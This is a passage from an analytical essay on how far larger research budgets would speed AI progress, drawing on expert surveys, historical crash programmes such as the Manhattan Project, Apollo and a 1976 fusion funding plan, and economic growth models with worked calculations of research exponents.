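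People with experience of the largest budgets were probably underrepresented in the sample. Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents.

### What the answers would mean in years

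Suppose that AI progressed at a steady pace over the decade and that halving the funding would have slowed it by 35%. AI would then have ended the decade where it actually was after six and a half years, and at the slower pace it would have needed about five and a half more years to reach the level it actually reached. If progress sped up during the decade, the field would have ended it less than three and a half years behind, because the missing 35% of progress would have come from the most recent, fastest years. In 2023, 60% of researchers said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

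A delay to human-level AI might delay an intelligence explosion by a different amount, because researchers are very unsure how long the gap between the two would be. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty.

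Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI have moved much earlier since AI Impacts began its surveys, but larger budgets are probably not the direct reason. The date by which researchers gave it even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio, which reported on the latest survey after its publication in September 2026. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when research budgets were still far below today's. Researchers were presumably reacting to what the new models could do. Money had helped build those models, so it may have changed the forecasts indirectly.

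The 2009 and 2022 answers differ greatly when put on the same scale. Suppose all AI research cost $10 billion a year in 2009, which is probably too high, and the imagined programme raised this tenfold. The AGI-09 respondents would then have expected ten times the money to make progress about 15% faster. In the 2022 answers, halving funding reduces the pace by 35%. If the same relationship holds for increases, ten times the money makes progress about four times as fast. The 31-year wait for the Turing test would then shrink to about seven and a half years, rather than the 27 that the AGI-09 respondents expected.

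The 2022 survey didn't ask about a tenfold increase, so the fourfold figure is a long extrapolation from its answers. Even so, the gap is too large for extrapolation alone to explain. By 2022, researchers had seen companies buy computing power and use it to build better models, which the AGI-09 respondents had not. The 2009 question also described a sudden, large increase in funding for a small field, while the 2022 question was about budgets that had grown over ten years, which gave laboratories time to train people and chip makers time to supply the laboratories.

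## Did earlier crash programmes get results sooner by spending more?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo probably reached their goals years earlier than they would have on ordinary budgets. In both cases, scientists already had good reason to think the goal was possible and knew roughly what they had to build. Two government AI programmes of the 1980s, one in Japan and one in the United States, missed their main goals, but neither spent enough to show what a very large budget can do. The United States also made a plan for fusion power that gave different arrival dates for different levels of funding, then spent less than even the latest of those dates required.

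### The Manhattan Project

Physicists learned of nuclear fission around the start of 1939, and several soon realised it might make a bomb possible. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for one in January 1942 and final approval that December, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By then physicists had strong evidence that a bomb could work. They also knew it needed enriched uranium or plutonium, but nobody had made more than tiny quantities of either.

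Manhattan Project engineers started building factories before they knew which production method was best. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they based their designs on unfinished research into three unproven processes and skipped the usual pilot plants, which led to repeated shutdowns during trial runs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending by the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. More than half of this, $990 million, went on K-25 and Y-12, the two largest plants at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by different methods. The accounts list $74 million for Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, and $70 million for other research and development, together less than 8% of the total.

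The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* concludes from a similar breakdown that the bomb was mostly a feat of engineering and construction. Most of the money did go to engineering and construction, but cheap research can still determine whether an expensive factory is useful. In 1944, researchers at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would detonate too early in the simple design they had planned. They spent about a year developing a much harder one. If they had failed, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have done little for the war effort.

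The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). It eventually cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the estimate, but its first test, in July 1945, was only some months late. The cost overran far more than the schedule because the government kept paying to stay on time, which few funders would do in peacetime.

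Germany is the closest comparison available. Its chemists had discovered fission and its army began nuclear research in 1939, but the government never paid for production plants on the American scale, and its physicists had not achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war. Money was not the only difference, though, because Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and Allied bombing disrupted the work.

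### Apollo

In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put a man into orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. The United States had just sent Alan Shepard on a fifteen-minute flight into space. The programme did not depend on an undiscovered scientific principle. Engineers could calculate the route with existing physics, and they had been developing the F-1, the rocket engine that Apollo would use, since the 1950s. They still had to choose how to land, and NASA decided only in 1962 to send a small separate lander down from lunar orbit.

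Apollo cost $19.4 billion between fiscal years 1960 and 1973. Nearly two-thirds of that was spent on the Saturn V rockets, the lunar landers and the spacecraft that carried the crews. Those sums include design and testing as well as the vehicles that flew, so the accounts don't show how much was spent on research. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because most of the equipment had to be built well before it could be used.

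### Two AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Researchers planned to build, within about ten years, parallel computers that reasoned by logical deduction, and hoped these would eventually hold conversations, translate and give expert advice. The government spent roughly $400 million. The researchers built parallel machines and software for them, but ordinary computers improved quickly and cost far less, so companies showed little interest in the new machines. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

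The American Strategic Computing Initiative was partly a response to the Japanese project. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 at about $100 million a year, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a workshop paper by Levin and Maas on how to tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a "Manhattan Project" away. The paper describes the programme's aim as what people would now call AGI, but DARPA's stated targets were narrower: a self-driving military vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. The test vehicle could follow a road slowly, but DARPA abandoned it before the programme ended. The programme was more successful at supporting the development of parallel computers.

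Both programmes were far smaller than the Manhattan Project. Strategic Computing's yearly budget was about 0.002% of US GDP, compared with about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what an enormous AI budget would have achieved.

Simple arithmetic suggests that spending more in the 1980s would not have achieved much, even if researchers had known today's methods. If the United States had spent 0.4% of GDP in 1985, about $17 billion, entirely on Cray X-MP supercomputers, it could have bought some 1,100 of them at about $15 million each. Each performed around 800 million operations per second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, required about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken all of those machines roughly ten thousand years, so researchers would still have had to wait for cheaper chips.

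### A fusion plan with a date for each budget

The closest earlier attempt to turn a research budget into a timeline is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan sets out five levels of funding, called Logics, and estimates when each would lead to a demonstration reactor that could supply electricity. The table gives their dates and total costs, in 1978 dollars, from fiscal year 1978 until the reactor starts. Dividing each total by the number of years gives the average annual budget.

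| Level of funding | Average per year | Total cost | Reactor starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | not stated | not stated | possibly never |
| Logic II: moderately expanding | $580 million | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| Logic III: aggressive | $740 million | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic IV: accelerated | $920 million | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | $1.55 billion | $20.1 billion | about 1990 |

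Moving from Logic II to Logic IV raises annual spending by 59% and cuts the time from 28 years to 16, which makes progress 75% faster. The gain in speed is more than proportional because the planners, in estimating costs, assumed that the programme needed much the same set of experimental machines at any pace. A faster programme would build them sooner and spend fewer years paying staff and running costs.

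The last step, from Logic IV to Logic V, is much less efficient. It costs 68% more per year and saves only three years. Construction costs nearly double, from $5.7 billion to $10.8 billion, because the planners expected to build more machines in parallel instead of waiting for results from earlier ones. The Manhattan Project also built in parallel at Oak Ridge to guard against failure.

The planners warned that the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering, and on how much risk the programme would accept. Under Logic III, for example, a decision in 1979 to wait for more evidence before building the next large machine could have delayed the reactor from 1998 to 2004. That six-year delay, with no change in funding, would have been almost as long as the seven-year gap between the dates for Logics II and III.

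The plan appeared when fusion budgets were rising fast. Annual funding had grown from $33.3 million in 1972 to $166.3 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a later assessment of the fusion programme. But the administration chose a slower and cheaper path, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). In 1980 Congress passed a law that set the year 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but it did not provide the money the law authorised. By 1985 the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) was saying that the country's energy and economic circumstances had changed, and its priorities with them.

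The annual cost seems to have mattered more than the total. In 1979 officials estimated that a reactor would cost $12.1 billion if built by 1995 and $11.9 billion if built by 2000, so a five-year delay would save only $0.2 billion. But the faster schedule needed more than $1 billion a year at its peak, compared with $700 million for the slower one. Rowberg thinks the annual cost was probably the main reason officials did not choose the faster schedule.

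Dean (2004), who had chaired the group that wrote the plan, compares it with the programme's actual history in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The programme's 1990 budget was $318 million, about a quarter of what Logic III required that year after adjusting for inflation. Congress cut funding from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. The United States built no major new machine on the planned route after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which Congress had approved in the mid-1970s.

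The chart therefore cannot count as a failed forecast, because its dates depended on funding that nobody supplied. It is also not evidence that fusion lacked only money, since the absence of a reactor could also be explained by physics that was harder than the planners thought. In 1979 GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that disappointments were possible and that the government's public statements were too optimistic.

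The start date of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor is one small part of the plan that can be checked. The planners expected the reactor to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982, so a wait of five years became six and a half. If all of Logic III had slipped in proportion, the demonstration reactor would have arrived around 2005 instead of 1998, even with full funding. The later stages were less well understood, so they might well have slipped further.

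### When a crash programme can work

Levin and Maas argue that a crash programme helps only after researchers have solved the main theoretical problems. They doubt that the United States would have had a bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons research in 1932, because nobody yet knew which problems the engineers should work on. A problem's "surface area", in their terms, is how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Once the surface area is large enough, a government could "sprint" to the goal in several years, a stage they call the "runway".

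The sprint they had in mind would have ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects, and they suggested about $80 billion a year as a historical guide. They thought it most likely that AI would reach a runway eventually but had not done so by 2020. They also thought AI might already be on the runway, if building larger versions of GPT-3 was enough. Or there might be no runway, because AGI depended on one last insight that would cost little to apply once someone had it. In that case, even a huge budget might not bring the date forward much.

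The argument fits the 1932 example well, but it is hard to tell at the time whether its condition is met. The 1976 fusion planners had a schedule of machines and a list of 21 technical areas, each with its own sequence of tests. The path looked clear on paper, but they could not be sure that the physics would allow the plan to work. The Manhattan Project's leaders still had to solve a serious problem in bomb design two years after committing to the factories. A crash programme can succeed with scientific problems still unsolved, but only if someone can solve them before the money or the time runs out.

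The 1985 calculation adds a condition that Levin and Maas discuss less. A field can have a workable theory and still not be ready for a crash programme because its equipment is too expensive. In that case, more money can bring results sooner only if it also makes the equipment cheaper.

### Is AI on the runway in 2026?

Levin and Maas propose looking for six signs:

- Researchers can name a set of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
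- They can estimate how results depend on computing power, data and other inputs.
- Progress depends heavily on things that money can buy, such as hardware, and less on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each likely obstacle can go ahead in parallel.
- Experiments give quick feedback.
- Companies and governments with inside knowledge behave as if a larger budget would help.

AI research now depends on capital, since computing power takes up most of Anthropic's research budget. As long as chips are available, a company can turn money into research inputs far more directly than it could if research depended on hiring a few exceptional theorists.

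The behaviour of AI companies has changed even more. In 2020, no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that the field was not ready. They also believed that private companies effectively could not mount a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project. OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend roughly $64 billion a year on research, not far below the suggested $80 billion. By this measure, AI is much closer to the runway or already on it.

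But the signal is weaker than it would have been in 2020. Investors now also fund AI because customers buy it, so they can back a laboratory without believing that AGI is close. As for governments, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) asked forecasters when such a project would start. In October 2025 their combined estimate was November 2027, so they did not think one had begun.

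Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task falls as they add computing power and data. Predicting when a model will be able to do a researcher's job is much harder, and even the yearly gain from better methods is very uncertain. A government could use the error predictions to plan a larger training run, but not to set a reliable date for AGI.

Small tests in AI are quick and software needs no factory, but large training runs are slow. AI is still probably faster to experiment with than fusion, where each major machine took years to build.

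AI research is less protected against the failure of one approach than the number of companies suggests. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how engineers at Oak Ridge pursued three different enrichment technologies, and Hanford made plutonium. A flaw in one method would not necessarily have affected the others. Nearly all the leading AI companies train large neural networks in similar ways, so if that approach has a fundamental limit, those companies will all reach it.

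The least convincing sign is the list of six sub-problems in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a contested forum post: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The post argues that large language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim about reliability is hard to reconcile with the growing share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems do with only broad human oversight. Still, about half of the AI researchers in Cybernews' small poll thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, nobody can yet write the roadmap that a crash programme requires.

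An intelligence explosion may need a less complete roadmap than AGI does, because it could happen before AI reaches human level. Automating AI research is also a clearer goal than AGI, which researchers still define in different ways.

AI in 2026 looks ready for a crash programme if the current approach can automate AI research, and much less ready if it can't. AI companies also already spend so much that they have less room for a large increase. Ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research would be about $640 billion a year, or 2% of US GDP, well above the share that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak.

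### The programmes people remember

Levin and Maas think that AGI will probably have a runway because the most comparable projects all succeeded through large-scale engineering. They list the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the LIGO gravitational-wave detector and the Large Hadron Collider. But the list includes only projects that worked. It leaves out ITER, the international fusion reactor, which they mention a few pages earlier. Strategic Computing appears only in a footnote, as a case where DARPA started too early. The list also omits discoveries that came from a small team with a new idea, because they never became large projects.

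After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy research between 1975 and 1980 (in 2008 dollars), about the same as Apollo's annual average. The Congressional Research Service notes that people generally regard this research as less successful than Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Energy officials wanted more varied sources of energy, less pollution and profitable technology, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Oil prices then fell sharply, and the government closed its synthetic fuels programme in 1986. Much of the disappointment therefore came from markets and politics, and more research money would not have prevented it.

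Even a complete list of large programmes would overstate what money can do, because governments usually fund a crash programme after scientists have persuaded them that it can work. Proposals that looked hopeless and received no money do not appear among the failures. The successes therefore come mostly from fields that were already close to a result, where a smaller budget might also have succeeded, but later. There is no good record of what happens when a government spends 0.4% of GDP on a problem that experts think is decades away.

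Manhattan and Apollo also had the unusual advantage of serving a single government customer and not needing millions of people to adopt the result, according to researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* Energy technology has to compete in a market before it is useful. AI products do too, but an AI system that does AI research needs only one customer at first, the company that built it.

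## How much faster does research go when its budget grows?

Doubling a research budget probably makes research about 15% to 50% faster, although the evidence for any particular figure is weak. Part of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing researchers. The new researchers duplicate some of one another's work or have to wait for results. Improvements also tend to get harder to find as a technology advances, so a fixed budget produces slower progress each year. In a simple economic model that includes these effects, how many years extra money saves depends heavily on how fast budgets were already growing.

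### Higher pay instead of more research

A field has only so many experts at any one time, so when a government or company spends more on research, employers compete for them and pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in a regular US household survey. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because most research spending went on pay, he concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

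*Rerouting the pork barrel*, a magazine column on the study, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get the same pay rises. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. Employers without government money also had to match the higher wages, so federal spending reduced how much research they could afford, an effect Goolsbee calls crowding out.

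The loss depends on how many people higher pay attracts. If 10% higher pay brings in about 5% more researchers, an industry that doubles its spending on pay gets only 26% more researchers, each earning 59% more. Over a longer period, more students should enter the field in response to higher pay. But Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that American universities limit this response, so subsidising companies' demand for scientists may achieve little unless universities also train more of them.

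AI companies bid aggressively for researchers in 2025. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief disputed his account. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. When a researcher moves from one company to another, the first company loses roughly what the second gains, so the field does little more research overall. The field may benefit slightly if the researcher knows which experiments have failed and saves the new employer from repeating them.

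Even so, AI companies probably lose a smaller share of their budgets to higher pay than the programmes Goolsbee studied. Costs other than compute made up at most 39% of Anthropic's research expense in the first half of 2026. If all of that was pay, raising every salary by half with no new hires would increase the research bill by only about a fifth. Some extra spending on compute also goes to higher prices, though, since Anthropic paid more per unit for capacity it needed at short notice.

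Dividing a budget by average pay measures research effort better than the budget itself does, but it can still overstate that effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that the next person hired may be less productive than existing staff. If the best candidates were hired first, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the amount of skilled work.

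### Duplicated work and waiting

Even if a company gets twice as much research effort, its research may not go twice as fast, because of the "stepping on toes" problem described earlier. Some researchers also have to wait for an experiment to finish before they know what to try next, and hiring more people doesn't shorten the experiment.

Economists describe these losses with a parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda). Multiplying research effort by k multiplies the pace of research by k^λ. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. When λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes research about 41% faster, and ten times the effort makes it about 3.2 times as fast. When λ is 0, extra effort does not speed up research. The exponent could be above 1 if researchers helped one another enough to outweigh the duplication.

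λ describes what happens when more people work at the same moment. A hundred people working for one year generally achieve less than ten people working for ten years, because the smaller group can learn from its early results before choosing its later experiments. Spreading the same effort over more time avoids some of the loss, but then the result comes later.

### Ideas that get harder to find

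Research can also slow down without any change in the number of people doing it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across a range of industries, products and firms. The paper defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and found that it was falling sharply in nearly every case.

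For decades, the number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That increase took place over roughly forty years, or twenty doublings, so each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before.

The ideas-get-harder exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a technology improves. Each time the technology doubles, the growth rate from the same research effort falls by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 1, the chip figures imply a β of about 0.2, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3.1, also assuming that λ is 1. At that value, each doubling of productivity would require nearly nine times as many researchers to keep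 growth at the same rate. In their data, US productivity grew about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew nearly 30-fold.

Other economists dispute what these figures mean. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues argue that research could be producing as many ideas as before while other things, such as regulation or weaker competition, keep those ideas from raising productivity. They followed US firms from 1977 to 2021 and used patents to measure ideas. Patents per dollar of inflation-adjusted research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, but the number of widely cited and breakthrough patents per dollar rose even at those companies.

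Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones could be more important and harder to find. But firms whose patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken over the four decades. It probably would have weakened if firms had simply started to patent more trivial ideas.

The dispute affects the economy-wide figure more than the chip figure, because transistor density measures the technology directly. For chips, critics have instead questioned how Bloom and colleagues counted the researchers who contributed to improvements. The chip case is also closer to AI, since algorithmic progress also measures the technology directly, but there is no particular reason to expect AI to have the same β.

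### Turning effort into a waiting time

Economists combine the two exponents in a model based on work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and E is research effort, adjusted for any increase in pay or prices. The constant θ converts effort into progress. More effort makes A grow faster, while a higher A slows its growth.

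To find how long a target takes, write the growth rate as (1/A) · dA/dt and move every A to the same side:

A^(β−1) dA = θ · E^λ dt

Adding up both sides from the starting level A₀ to the target A₁ gives

(A₁^β − A₀^β) / β = θ × (the sum of E^λ over the time taken)

The left side depends only on the starting level, the target and β. The target therefore represents a fixed amount of work, and researchers complete it at a rate of θ · E^λ a year. If effort is constant, the wait T is

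T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β · θ · E^λ)

The wait is proportional to E^(−λ), so multiplying effort by k divides the wait by k^λ. The table applies this to a target that would otherwise take ten years.

| λ | Wait with twice the effort | Wait with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.3 | 8.1 years | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 8.7 years | 6.3 years |

Extra effort removes the same proportion of the wait whatever the value of β, but β does affect how long the wait is to begin with. With constant effort, each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as long as the previous one. With the β for chips, that is about 15% longer each time, so after ten doublings the next one takes four times as long as the first.

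The table also assumes that ten times the budget buys ten times the effort. If higher pay and chip prices absorbed half the money, effort would rise only fivefold. With a λ of 0.5, the ten-year wait would fall to about 4.5 years instead of 3.2.

### When effort is already growing

AI companies are already increasing their research effort. OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. A target that looks ten years away at today's level of effort might be only a few years away if effort keeps growing at that rate, which leaves less time for extra money to save.

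Suppose a company plans to increase its effort at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is E₀ · e^(gt). If the company now raises its effort to k times the planned level and keeps it at that multiple, effort still grows at rate g but starts from k · E₀. The original plan would have taken ln(k)/g years to reach that level, because e^(gt) equals k when t = ln(k)/g, so the larger budget puts the company that many years ahead of its plan.

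But the company reaches its target less than ln(k)/g years sooner, because it still has to do the useful research it would have done in those years under the original plan.

The exact saving comes from setting the amount of work equal in the two cases. If the original wait was T and the new wait is T′, then

k^λ · (e^(λgT′) − 1) = e^(λgT) − 1

Solving for the time saved gives

T − T′ = ln(k)/g − ln[1 + (k^λ − 1) · e^(−λgT)] / (λg)

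If k is above 1, a company always falls short of the ceiling, but the gap shrinks as the original wait gets longer. A company therefore gets close to the ceiling only if its target was far away.

Suppose that effort doubles every year, the target is five years away and λ is 0.5. The right side of the equation for T′ is 2^2.5 − 1, or about 4.66. If the company doubles its effort throughout, k^λ is about 1.41, so 2^(T′/2) − 1 must equal 4.66/1.41, or about 3.29. T′ is then about 4.2 years, so the company reaches the target about 0.8 years sooner. The table gives the results for other values of λ.

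| λ | Years saved by twice the effort | Years saved by ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling | 1.0 | 3.3 |

λ matters less here than it does when effort is constant. If effort were constant, doubling it would cut a five-year wait by 2.5 years with a λ of 1 and by about eight months with a λ of 0.2. When effort doubles every year, the corresponding savings are a little under a year and about six months. Someone who knows how fast effort is growing can therefore estimate the benefit of a doubling fairly well, even with only a rough idea of λ.

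A temporary increase saves much less time. If the company in the example doubled its effort for the first year only, it would reach the target only about a month sooner. Little of the total work happens in the first year, because effort in the final year is many times larger. For the same reason, if a permanent doubling took a year to arrange, the company would reach the target only about a month later than if it had doubled its effort immediately.

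The earlier example, in which tripling a training budget gained a little over five months, used the same ceiling formula. It needed no subtraction because a larger training run benefits from the compute used in that run, while research depends on findings that accumulate over years.

### What the model leaves out

These calculations assume that research effort doesn't depend on the level of technology, A. But better AI can help researchers improve AI, so effort may rise as A does. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, think it plausible that this feedback will become a runaway loop. If it does, the waits will be shorter than the model predicts, with or without extra money. How much difference extra money would make at that stage is a separate question.

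The model also assumes smooth progress, but some improvements come suddenly. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became steadily more efficient from 2013 until 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues therefore test versions of the model in which progress varies at random and can jump.

If a target depends on a single breakthrough, extra effort makes it likely to come sooner but can't guarantee a date. Suppose the chance of finding the breakthrough is the same every year and the average wait is ten years. With ten times the effort and a λ of 0.5, the average wait falls to 3.2 years, but there is still about a 4% chance of waiting more than ten years. Even on the original budget, there was a 26% chance of success within three years, so an early success wouldn't show that the extra money had caused it.

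Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. A sudden tenfold budget increase would not meet that condition.

Finally, results take time even after researchers have found the right method. If the last year of a ten-year wait is a fixed delay, perhaps for a large training run and the testing that follows, extra effort can shorten only the other nine. With ten times the effort and a λ of 0.5, the wait falls to 3.8 years, compared with 3.2 if there were no fixed delay. Fixed delays matter most for the largest budgets, because they make up a larger share of the remaining wait.

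### How good is the evidence on λ?

Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β much more reliably than either exponent alone. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the US data, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, so the ratio is about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 would fit that history, and so would a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.73. But doubling research effort would double the pace of research in the first case and raise it by only 15% in the second.

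Erdil and colleagues tried to separate the exponents using the same yearly data, from 1948 to 2014. Effort and productivity rose together so closely (their correlation was 0.974) that 67 years of data contained about as much information on this point as three independent years. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. An estimate this imprecise from national data is little help in predicting the effect of a larger budget. The problem might also lie in how Bloom and colleagues measured effort.

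Studies that compare countries or firms have more variation to draw on. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many such studies and found an average exponent of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured inputs by labour, as one would expect if part of any extra spending goes on higher wages. However, the results varied widely, and Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency for journals to prefer striking results.

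Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use 0.4 as a typical exponent for research labour, based on earlier estimates that ranged from about 0.1 to 0.85. Their model gives equipment a separate exponent, so research speeds up more when both researchers and equipment double than when only the number of researchers doubles. A larger AI budget usually pays for both.

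Fort and colleagues measured how the number of patents a firm produced changed with its research spending. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents (an exponent of 0.26), and by the 2010s with about 4.8% more (0.48). They warn that these figures don't establish cause, since a firm may spend more because it already has promising ideas. A single firm's results can also differ from those of a whole field, because some of its new patents may be for inventions that a competitor would otherwise have patented, and other firms may benefit from its discoveries without paying.

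Economists who model AI progress still have to choose a value for λ. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes the ratio of the exponents for software, about 1.25, from earlier research, but it also needs a separate value for λ. Its documentation uses 0.4 in one calculation and 0.14 in another, presumably by mistake. Ten times the effort would make software research 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4, but only 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.14.

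The surveys and the fusion plan described earlier also imply values of λ, although neither was designed to estimate it. For instance, respondents to the 2022 survey thought that halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by 25%, which implies a λ of about 0.4. The table puts all of this evidence on one scale, but its rows are only roughly comparable because some measure spending and others measure researchers.

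| Source | λ or nearest equivalent | Effect of doubling the input |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in 2009, funding | 0.06 | 4% faster |
| Sequeira and Neves, average of many studies | 0.2 | 15% faster |
| Fort and colleagues, patents within firms | 0.26 to 0.48 | 20% to 39% more patents |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, research labour | 0.4 | 32% faster |
| AI researchers in 2022, number of researchers | 0.4 | 33% faster |
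| AI researchers in 2022, funding | 0.6 | 54% faster |
| Fusion plan, moderate to accelerated funding | 1.2 | 130% faster |
| Fusion plan, accelerated to maximum funding | 0.4 | 32% faster |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | 1.33, with a standard error of 0.8 | unclear |

Most of the values lie between 0.2 and 0.6, which suggests that doubling a budget would make research about 15% to 50% faster. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because they come from sources as different as patents, expert opinions and planned reactors, and none comes from observing what a leading AI company achieved with a larger budget. The 2022 answers come closest to the AI case.

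## Which limits algorithmic progress more, researchers or computing power?

Computing power probably limits AI research somewhat more than researchers do now, judging by how the leading laboratories divide their money. It is much less clear what a company could achieve with far more researchers and no more compute. The main attempt to estimate this for AI laboratories gives two opposite answers, depending on how it measures compute. Researchers discovered many past improvements with very little compute, but some of the most valuable ones help only in large training runs.

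### How easily can researchers replace compute?

Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is researchers' work, and Y is research output before any loss from duplicated effort. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α reflects how much compute contributes today, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

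If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can keep raising its output by adding researchers alone. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually sets a ceiling. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but each extra researcher adds less than the last.

Suppose the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. A company hires ten times as many researchers and buys no more compute. Since 10^−0.2 is about 0.63, the expression in brackets is the average of 1 and 0.63, or about 0.815. Raising that to the power −5 shows that output grows about 2.8 times. As the number of researchers grows without limit, the researcher term approaches zero, the expression in brackets approaches 0.5, and output approaches a ceiling of 32 times its original level.

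| ρ | σ | Output with 10× the researchers | Output with 100× the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Getting halfway to the ceiling of 32 would take about 14,000 times as many researchers, so the falling returns along the way matter far more to any real company than the ceiling does. At a ρ of −1, a tenfold increase in researchers brings output to nine-tenths of the ceiling for that value. Duplicated work lowers all of these figures further. With a λ of 0.5, for example, 2.8 times the output makes research only about 1.7 times as fast.

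### A budget can buy both

A company with ten times the money can spend it on both researchers and computing power. If it buys ten times as much of each, the formula gives ten times the output, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling therefore limits what the extra money can achieve only when the company can't buy enough of one input in time.

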